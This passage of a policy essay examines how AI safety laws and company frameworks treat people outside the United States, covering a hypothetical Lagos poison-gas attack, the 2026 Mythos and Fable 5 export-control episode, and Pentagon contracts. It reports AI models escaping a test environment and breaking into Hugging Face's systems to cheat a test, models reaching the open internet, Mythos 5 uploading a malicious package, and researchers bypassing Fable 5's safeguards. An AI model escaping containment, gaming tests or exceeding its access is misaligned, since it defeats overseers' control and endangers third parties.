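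| OpenAI, April 2025 | "thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars" | No deadline | None named | Not required | "may adjust" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Mass casualties, severe harm; no figure | Aims to inform appropriate governments; no deadline | None named | Not required | Adoption may depend on other companies |
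| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Severe threats to public health, national security, social stability | No deadline | None named | Not required | No clause on rivals |
| SB 53 (California) | "more than 50 people" or over $1 billion | State emergency office, 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | None named | Not required | Leaves out lawful federal activity |
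| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | State office, 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None named | Not required | Leaves out lawful federal activity |
| EU AI Act and code | One death, for incident reports | EU AI Office; 10 days for a death under the code | None named | Optional | Leaves out military and national security uses |

A developer could test only in English and still comply with all seven documents. Safeguards can be weaker in other languages, as Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, points out in CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026). The documents also give people abroad no right to a hearing. The EU code lists surveys and community consultations among the ways to study a model's effects, but it leaves the choice to the developer. Anthropic promises an outside review of some risk reports and requires reviewers to have expertise and no financial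 interest in the company, but it doesn't require any of them to come from another country.

In practice, the foreigners who get early access to a model are mostly officials of rich allies, such as the British testers at AISI. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of government institutes that test AI.

### Sixty deaths in Lagos

Suppose a man in Lagos talks an American chatbot into helping him make a poison gas, then releases it in a crowded market and kills 60 people.

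California's definition covers a chemical attack that kills 60 people abroad. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so 20 deaths and 40 maimed survivors would also be enough. The legislature wrote "people" without specifying where they live. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists help in creating or releasing chemical weapons among the scenarios the law covers.

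Whether the deaths count depends on how they happen. If the chatbot helps the man plan an arson attack that kills the same 60 people, they probably don't count, because fire is not a chemical weapon and a human being was in charge throughout. If an AI agent causes the deaths by shutting down a hospital's power supply on its own, they count, since the law covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without "meaningful human oversight", but they probably don't if the man directs the agent at each step. If the recipe for the gas was publicly accessible, the company can argue that the risk came from public information, which the law excludes. If the chatbot gives bad medical advice in Yoruba that kills 60 patients over a year, the deaths don't count, because they didn't happen in a single incident or result from a listed type of attack.

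These distinctions would apply equally to 60 deaths in Los Angeles. But some harms outside the definition, such as bad advice in a language the developer hardly tested, are more likely in Lagos.

The companies' own frameworks need a different analysis because their thresholds concern what a model can do. Sixty deaths fall far short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and further short of a pandemic. But Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical weapons, and the company already applies safeguards designed for that ability. The Lagos attack would therefore be evidence that those safeguards had failed, whatever the death toll. Anthropic would have to discuss the consequences in a risk report, but the policy gives no outside body the power to order a remedy.

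One death would be enough to count as a serious incident under the EU Act, because the definition includes "the death of a person" and has no geographical limit. If the same chatbot is on sale in Europe, a company's argument that a killing in Nigeria is outside a European regulator's concern would seem weak, since people in Europe could exploit the flaw that the man used. The EU would, though, be more concerned with the flaw than with the victims.

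### Who would tell Nigeria

The Nigerian police would know that 60 people had died, but they might not know that a chatbot had helped or that the same account had asked about a second market. The developer could find both facts in its records.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents, the law's term for harm like this, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but foreign governments are not on that list. If people are still in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and the law's examples include police with jurisdiction. The Lagos police have jurisdiction over a murder in Lagos, so a conscientious company could read this as a duty to call them.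 But the clause ends with "as required by law", and a cautious company lawyer would probably advise alerting only the FBI.

New York will require faster reporting but give no more consideration to people abroad. Under the RAISE Act, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office must also accept incident reports from the public, so a doctor in Lagos who suspected that an AI model had caused harm could perhaps report it there. Signatories of the EU code have ten days to report a death to the AI Office in Brussels, which may involve the national authorities of EU member states.

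None of the seven documents requires anyone to warn Nigeria. The best argument that someone must is the host state's duty to warn under the no-harm rule, which would bind the US government rather than the company. The US government has started to build one such channel. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. It makes sense to start with China, the rival whose misreading of an accident could be most dangerous, but that hotline won't help the police in Lagos.

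Nigeria could use its treaty with the United States on mutual help in criminal cases to ask for the man's chat logs, but it would first have to suspect that they exist. An employee of the developer who tipped off the Nigerian embassy would be taking a risk, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but again leaves out foreign governments.

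All of this assumes that the developer knows about the incident. If the man had downloaded an open model and run it on his own computer, the developer would have no record of his questions, and a reporting period that starts when the developer discovers the incident might never start.

The simplest fix would be to add a sentence requiring the developer, or the office that receives its report, to inform the government of the country where people died. If legislators worry about giving sensitive details to an abusive government, they could limit the notice to what the victims' country needs to protect people and investigate the crime, much as the 2001 articles on transboundary harm let the state hosting a hazardous activity withhold security secrets. Nigeria could also pass its own reporting law for chatbots offered there, as the EU did for models on its market. But a developer might respond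 by leaving Nigeria, and it would be far less willing to leave Europe.

### When safety depends on rivals

According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe.

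Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate its own AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. People abroad have most reason to fear the case in between, where several companies are close together and some are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

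OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

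The reasoning behind these clauses is flawed. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass poisoning in Lagos is 1 in 1,000, and the first badly guarded model raises it to 3 in 1,000. A second such model raises it only to 3.2 in 1,000, because the poisoner could have used the first. The second company can truthfully say that it added almost nothing. But if every company expects a rival to release such a model first, each can use this excuse in advance, and nobody takes responsibility for the increase from 1 to 3 in 1,000. The International Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in its climate opinion and held that small contributions to a shared harm still count.

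Anthropic's policy deals with the flaw better than OpenAI's. It requires Anthropic to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must both approve. These are real constraints, but everyone who applies them is part of Anthropic's own governance.

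American negligence law may be stricter. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer that loosened its safeguards could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals had done so. A widow from Lagos could make this argument in a Californian court, which has jurisdiction over a Californian company, although the judge might decide that Nigeria was the better place for the trial.

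The laws have no clause about competitors, but they leave room for developers to change their safety frameworks in response to them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the statute doesn't bar it from citing a competitor's relaxed rules as a reason.

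Governments also make exceptions for their own interests. The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, outside the procedures in these documents.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it, and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its makers intend. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American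 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly understated the effect. The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, since six weeks may set Anthropic back considerably against its rivals while barely changing the date when somebody, somewhere, has a dangerous model.

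Another of Anthropic's measures would do more. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland expects that if it keeps doing this as AI increasingly speeds up AI development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters think would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

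The length of the delay is an incomplete measure of its benefit, though, because Amodei said the point was to train the model under better conditions. If the extra weeks make the weights harder to steal, they could help a market trader in Lagos much more than a three-day delay alone would, but she has no way of knowing whether they did. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already criticized Anthropic's earlier promises, arguing that outside monitors restrain a company only when a government can punish it, as governments can with banks. He added that Amodei was worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed its shares eleven days before it announced the delay, and raised $81 billion.

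The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not appear to have required the delay, which Amodei presents as voluntary. His reasoning also treats foreigners' interests oddly. He rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Plenty of people outside the United States and China would probably agree, but others might prefer that neither country hurried, and nobody has asked them. The forecasters think reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so they want an early pause followed by hard bargaining with China.

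Amodei also proposes letting the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk to "the public". If Congress takes this up, it will have to decide whether "the public" includes people abroad. A regulator that counts only American residents would leave out nearly everyone a global catastrophe would kill. Adding "in the United States or abroad" after "the public" would include them.

### "All of humanity" in court

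The companies promise far more in their founding statements than in their thresholds. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that advanced AI will benefit "all of humanity" and says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary must act for another's benefit, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce the duty. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it under charity law. In 2025 they let the company restructure only after it had made commitments on safety and its mission. Their oversight has some effect, but both attorneys general answer to voters in their own states.

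Google DeepMind also says its mission is to benefit humanity. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so an outsider cannot enforce that statement.

Only stockholders can enforce the duty of Anthropic's directors to weigh the interests of people the company affects, and its listing in November made this easier. Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2 percent of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. A Nigerian pension fund could afford this and ask a court whether the directors had weighed the lives of people in Lagos at all. It would probably lose, because directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. The fund could sue only as an investor, so people in Lagos without a large enough shareholding could not bring the same case.

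California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, a tiny sum next to the $81 billion that Anthropic raised. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so enforcement depends on state officials.

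SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, which could have made the companies' more ambitious promises enforceable. But Anthropic deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI said that its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation is sensible drafting, but it also makes it harder for an attorney general to hold a company to its more ambitious promises.

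Machado objects that voluntary pledges bind only the company that makes them and do not guarantee the same protection in other countries. Amodei concedes part of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his argument that obeying an AI safety law should not shield a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Such liability may matter more to families in Lagos than anything in a charter.

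### Who chooses the risks

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to the whole way developers describe danger. In September, when warnings from AI leaders dominated the news, they argued that supposedly objective risks result from "human choices about what to name, measure, and address". Companies make many of those choices, and they favour technical problems with technical solutions. They address questions about people's rights, and who should make amends to them, later or not at all.

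Domino and Weedon think that if people see risk as something inside a model, they leave it to the developer to manage. Their example is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on the test. Press reports described a rogue agent. An independent investigation treated governance as outside its scope, although it described several human decisions that had contributed to the incident.

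Developers' safety frameworks differ on whether mass manipulation is a severe risk. In 2025 OpenAI removed it from the dangers its framework covers, and Fortune reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework a few months later, and the EU code names it as a systemic risk. Whether mass AI-written disinformation before a Nigerian election counts as a severe risk therefore depends partly on whose model wrote it. OpenAI also tracks only dangers that it can measure, which is reasonable for a testing programme but can leave out harms in places where few researchers work to measure them.

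Defenders of the frameworks can reasonably reply that the death thresholds ignore nationality and that many safeguards cannot favour one country even if a company wanted them to. A model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas protects people in Lagos as well as Los Angeles. Making companies very careful about weapons is therefore a fairly good way to protect Nigerians. A longer list of risks might also leave a safety team too little time for each, so that it missed the one that kills millions.

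I think this reply is right for poison gas, apart from the failure to tell Nigeria. It works less well for financial losses. Nigeria's annual output is roughly $300 billion, so a cyberattack could wipe out most of a year's national income and barely reach the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition. Output per person there is little more than a hundredth of California's. If property values follow incomes, an attack that ruined the same number of households in each place could do $1 billion of damage in California but only about $10 million in Nigeria, far below SB 53's threshold. A threshold set as a share of the victims' own economy would treat the two attacks alike.

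The exclusion of lawful federal activity also affects people abroad more than people in the United States, because the American government is much more likely to use lethal force abroad. If a lawful American military strike planned with the help of an AI model killed the same 60 people in the market, California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover their deaths.

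## Claude Mythos and the order that cut off foreign nationals

Holding back a model for safety came into conflict with sharing its protection on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and can write programs to exploit them. Instead of releasing it generally, the company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

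The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, are all American. About 50 organisations had access at first. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that the flaws found include a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker patched after a single evaluation. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

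In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly urged the European Union to demand access to the model, arguing that without it European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had it. The governor of the Bank of England also pressed for access, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that the top American banks already had the model. The only foreign body with the preview at that stage was Britain's AISI, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*.

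Around the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June Anthropic announced a bigger expansion anyway, to about 150 new organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

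### Eighteen days in June

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has safeguards that block most hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available to a limited group.

On Friday 12 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter in which the Commerce Department required it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model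 inside or outside the United States.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model.

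The controls came off in stages:

| From | American organisations | Foreign organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5; some early partners keep Mythos Preview | No access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 companies and institutions get Mythos 5 back | No access; foreign staff of the approved American organisations may use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns; approved organisations keep Mythos 5 | Fable 5 returns; no Mythos 5 at first |

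The figure of more than 100 comes from an unnamed source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The middle row matters most for people abroad. The order named foreigners, but for the first two weeks it affected everyone equally. On 26 June it began to treat foreigners differently in practice, because every organisation on the approved list was American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

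### Why a conversation might be an export

Export controls usually stop companies from shipping certain goods or designs without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American system. It can also privately notify a single company that something it sells now needs a licence, as it did here.

The rules also cover foreigners inside the United States, through what are called deemed exports. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to a visiting colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India, because she could take the knowledge home. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities, biochemical firms and computer companies among those that commonly need licences for deemed exports. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people are exempt.

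Under the order, a Kenyan nurse in Ohio with permanent residence could therefore have used Fable 5, if Anthropic had been able to tell her apart from other users, but a Kenyan student there on a visa could not. Although the student is a foreign national, she lives in the United States under American law and may pay American taxes, so even Nagel would have trouble denying her a claim to equal treatment.

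It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export, because only a "release" of technology can be a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, design or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress is also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

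The government's best answer is that someone could distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that programmers can also slowly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't count sharing the finished program as a deemed export.

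The letter's other legal basis fits even less well. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner, including those with no link to military intelligence. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to undo.

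### Anthropic or the White House

Journalists gave conflicting accounts of who was keeping the Europeans out. Some described it as Anthropic's choice. The Commission's spokesman said in May that officials had met with the company four or five times without getting access, and Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers and fewer chances of a leak. Others described it as the White House's choice. A Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald cited a person familiar with the matter who said EU access would probably need American approval, and TeckNexus reported that Anthropic had told the Commission to ask Washington first.

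Both accounts are partly right, because the answer changed over time. Until 12 June no public rule required Anthropic to get permission, and Anthropic said in its June announcement that it chose the new partners after "close collaboration" with the security industry and the US government. It added twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to in April, so either officials had changed their minds or their objection was not binding. Most likely, Anthropic made the list and the White House had an informal veto. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so it had good reason not to test how firm that veto was.

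From 12 June, the Commerce Department decided by law whether foreign nationals could have access. Britain, a close ally whose institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU was also negotiating with Washington instead of Anthropic.

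Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners kept Mythos Preview throughout, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. So if a foreign partner lost the Preview in June, Anthropic was probably being cautious, since the order did not require it.

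The distinction matters for responsibility because the June order was an act of the American state, unlike a company's own choice to withhold a product. But an affected state would lack a rule that the order had broken. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it to continue. The Court condemned the American embargo because it breached a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Trade treaties might give the EU a similar claim, but they contain exceptions for national security, which the United States reads very broadly.

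### Did the EU's cybersecurity agency ever have it?

The press followed the access of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, more closely than that of any other body, but the reports contradict each other. Constantin wrote that the June order cut ENISA off. The Next Web's article about the Brussels talks says this too, but also says that Anthropic was still discussing access for ENISA days before the order. Chatham House wrote that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later.

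ENISA almost certainly had no working access to Mythos in June. According to The Next Web, the agency's spokesperson said on 1 June that it had received an offer of access but that the terms were not yet settled. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access. On 1 July, after the controls had ended, the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). ENISA therefore lost an offer, which is a smaller loss than the headlines suggested, but the order delayed whatever protection the offer would have brought.

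ENISA got working access in September. On the 10th, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). AISI was already running the model in late July.

### A duty to share protection

A developer that builds a tool capable of breaking into foreign hospitals and banks might owe them some help in defending against it. Restricting access to the tool does not remove the danger. Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and The Next Web reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos itself soon after its limited launch. A developer that knows this and equips only some of the likely targets leaves the others without the means to protect themselves in time.

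A developer can warn people about particular flaws and help them with repairs, or give them the model so they can look for flaws themselves. These two kinds of help place quite different burdens on the developer.

Much of the first kind of help crosses borders without any special effort. When Mozilla repaired Firefox, users in Nairobi benefited too. Anthropic chose many of its new partners because they maintain code that organisations and governments around the world rely on. For most of these partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

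This way of choosing partners still leaves a gap. Only about sixteen countries have at least 100 million inhabitants, so a power grid or health records system that serves only Portugal or Ghana could never reach that figure, however badly an attack hurt the people there. People outside the country also have little reason to examine such software. This is the best argument for giving the model itself to foreign defenders, and it is stronger for Ghana than for Germany. But almost all the public pressure for access came from Europe, and the June expansion covered only a little over 15 countries, leaving most of the world's governments without access.

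The case against sharing is that every new user could leak the model. Suppose each organisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it each year. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent a year, and with 200 it is about 18 percent. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need abilities like these, and at that scale a leak would be nearly certain. The administration worried about this in April, and it also doubted that the secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group existed yet.

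The argument justifies a short list, but not one limited to American organisations. On these invented numbers, one more organisation adds about a tenth of a percentage point whether it is in Frankfurt or in Ohio. The administration could correctly reply that the American government can inspect an organisation in Ohio and prosecute its staff. It could also reply that the government knows less about how a foreign agency guards its secrets. But so far, how carefully organisations handle the model has not depended on their nationality. AISI, the foreign tester with the best reputation, had a serious accident with Mythos 5 in July. In September Anthropic reported that four of its own models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing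 Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI's conduct is also evidence that sharing was possible. In May it agreed to give its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission's AI Office and to European companies and governments. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", a statement that also promoted OpenAI to Anthropic's disappointed customers.

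FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks and stood to gain from access, raised the objection that deserves most weight. It warned in April that immediate, broad access would itself endanger the banks, because a large number of newly found flaws could overwhelm the staff who have to deal with them. Anthropic similarly says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. If so, most organisations abroad would gain more from a specific warning and an engineer to help with the fix than from the model. The Bundesbank's argument holds for large banks with big security teams, but a login to Mythos would be close to useless on its own for a district hospital in Ghana.

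The duty to warn is therefore the easier one to defend. It imposes little burden, and it resembles a host state's duty to notify others of a danger it knows about. An intelligence service would probably be its main opponent. Chatham House writes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks prefers that their vulnerabilities stay unfixed. Nobody has shown that the agency's interest influenced who got access, but it makes it harder for people abroad to trust that the White House limited access only for safety.

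No one could have enforced either version of the duty in 2026. The trusteeship theory would at least have required American officials to hear the Europeans and give reasons. They did both to some extent, but only for governments with enough influence to get a meeting.

### A duty not to cut people off without notice

Someone who invites others to depend on a service arguably should not withdraw it overnight. The company that sells it can foresee that customers will build their work around it, give up alternatives and train staff. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) found frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

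The damage in June was probably modest. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the order arrived, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, which was too little time for anyone to become very dependent on it. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers could switch back. Defenders who needed Mythos 5 for their own security lost more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

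Governments were alarmed that one letter could cut off foreign nationals. The French AI and Digital Council called this the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about, and compared it with Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. The European Commission said that the controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Fortune (2026) wrote that European companies had become collateral damage in a quarrel between the administration and one American developer.

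The defence of the order has two parts, one of which is urgency. If officials believed that anyone could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool, they had reason to fear that two weeks' notice would give attackers two weeks to use it. That would justify a sudden cut-off if the belief were well founded, which is hard to tell from outside. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. In July the head of BIS told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

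Export control was also the only tool available. According to a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order was a clumsy attempt at AI safety and singled out foreigners because export control does so by nature. The models were unavailable in America as well as in France, which suggests that cutting Europe off was not the aim. The commentary seems right about the motive, at least until 26 June. After that, Commerce had a list of exempt organisations and could have added the Bank of England or ENISA, but it chose only American ones.

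The lack of a better tool is a weak excuse for the result, because the government had decided not to have one. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and deliberately avoided a licensing system. The Alabama arbitrators rejected a similar excuse from Britain. A licensing statute could let an agency stop an unsafe model for everyone, regardless of nationality, with reasons and a right of appeal.

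Anthropic bears a smaller share of the blame. According to the official, it refused to delay the release voluntarily, though a delay of a few days might have spared its customers the shutdown. It could also have warned customers abroad that the US government might shut the model off.

Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality also helped people abroad, because American companies lost the model too and had good reason to complain to Washington. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare controls for them. If developers and their customers do this well, the next order could cut off people abroad without disrupting American companies, which would then have less reason to act as their most useful allies.

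### Since July

The 30 June letter that lifted the controls set conditions. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of either model, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. No foreign government is a party to this arrangement, so the people most likely to lose access have no say in when it ends. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

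European access remains narrow. According to Techzine's September report, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and neither ENISA nor AISI received the newer Mythos 5.1. The report also says that the Commission and ENISA are drawing up a blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

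The EU gained some leverage of its own on 2 August, when the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk became enforceable. The Commission had said in May that it would use its powers to get Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP. ENISA got access five weeks after the rules became enforceable, though neither side has said whether the new powers were the reason. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The powers let officials examine a model that a company sells in Europe, but they don't oblige the company to give a German bank access to it, and they would not help against another order from Washington.

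Other governments concluded that they should depend less on the United States. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) had predicted this in June. French leaders called on Paris to speed up its support for the French developer Mistral, which had already begun working with the bank BNP Paribas on a European alternative to Mythos. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, which Chatham House expects to deepen fears in the countries left out. Some countries prefer Chinese models that anyone can download and no foreign official can switch off.

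That independence creates risks for everyone else. If a downloadable model turns out to be very good at hacking hospitals, its developer cannot take it back from people who have copied it. Each country that builds its own equivalent of Mythos also adds another place from which such a model can leak.

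## Military contracts that limit surveillance of Americans

When Anthropic chose its Mythos partners, it was already in a dispute with the US government over how the American military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses, one of which was mass surveillance of Americans. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon proposed any limit on mass surveillance of non-Americans.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Tom's Hardware reports that a $200 million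 contract was at stake. Amodei refused on the 26th, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the 27th, the day the deadline expired.

### Whom the terms cover

The OpenAI wording below comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which gives only extracts from the contract.

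| Term | Wording | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | Americans, without a definition |
| Amodei's February statement | No "mass domestic surveillance" | People in the United States |
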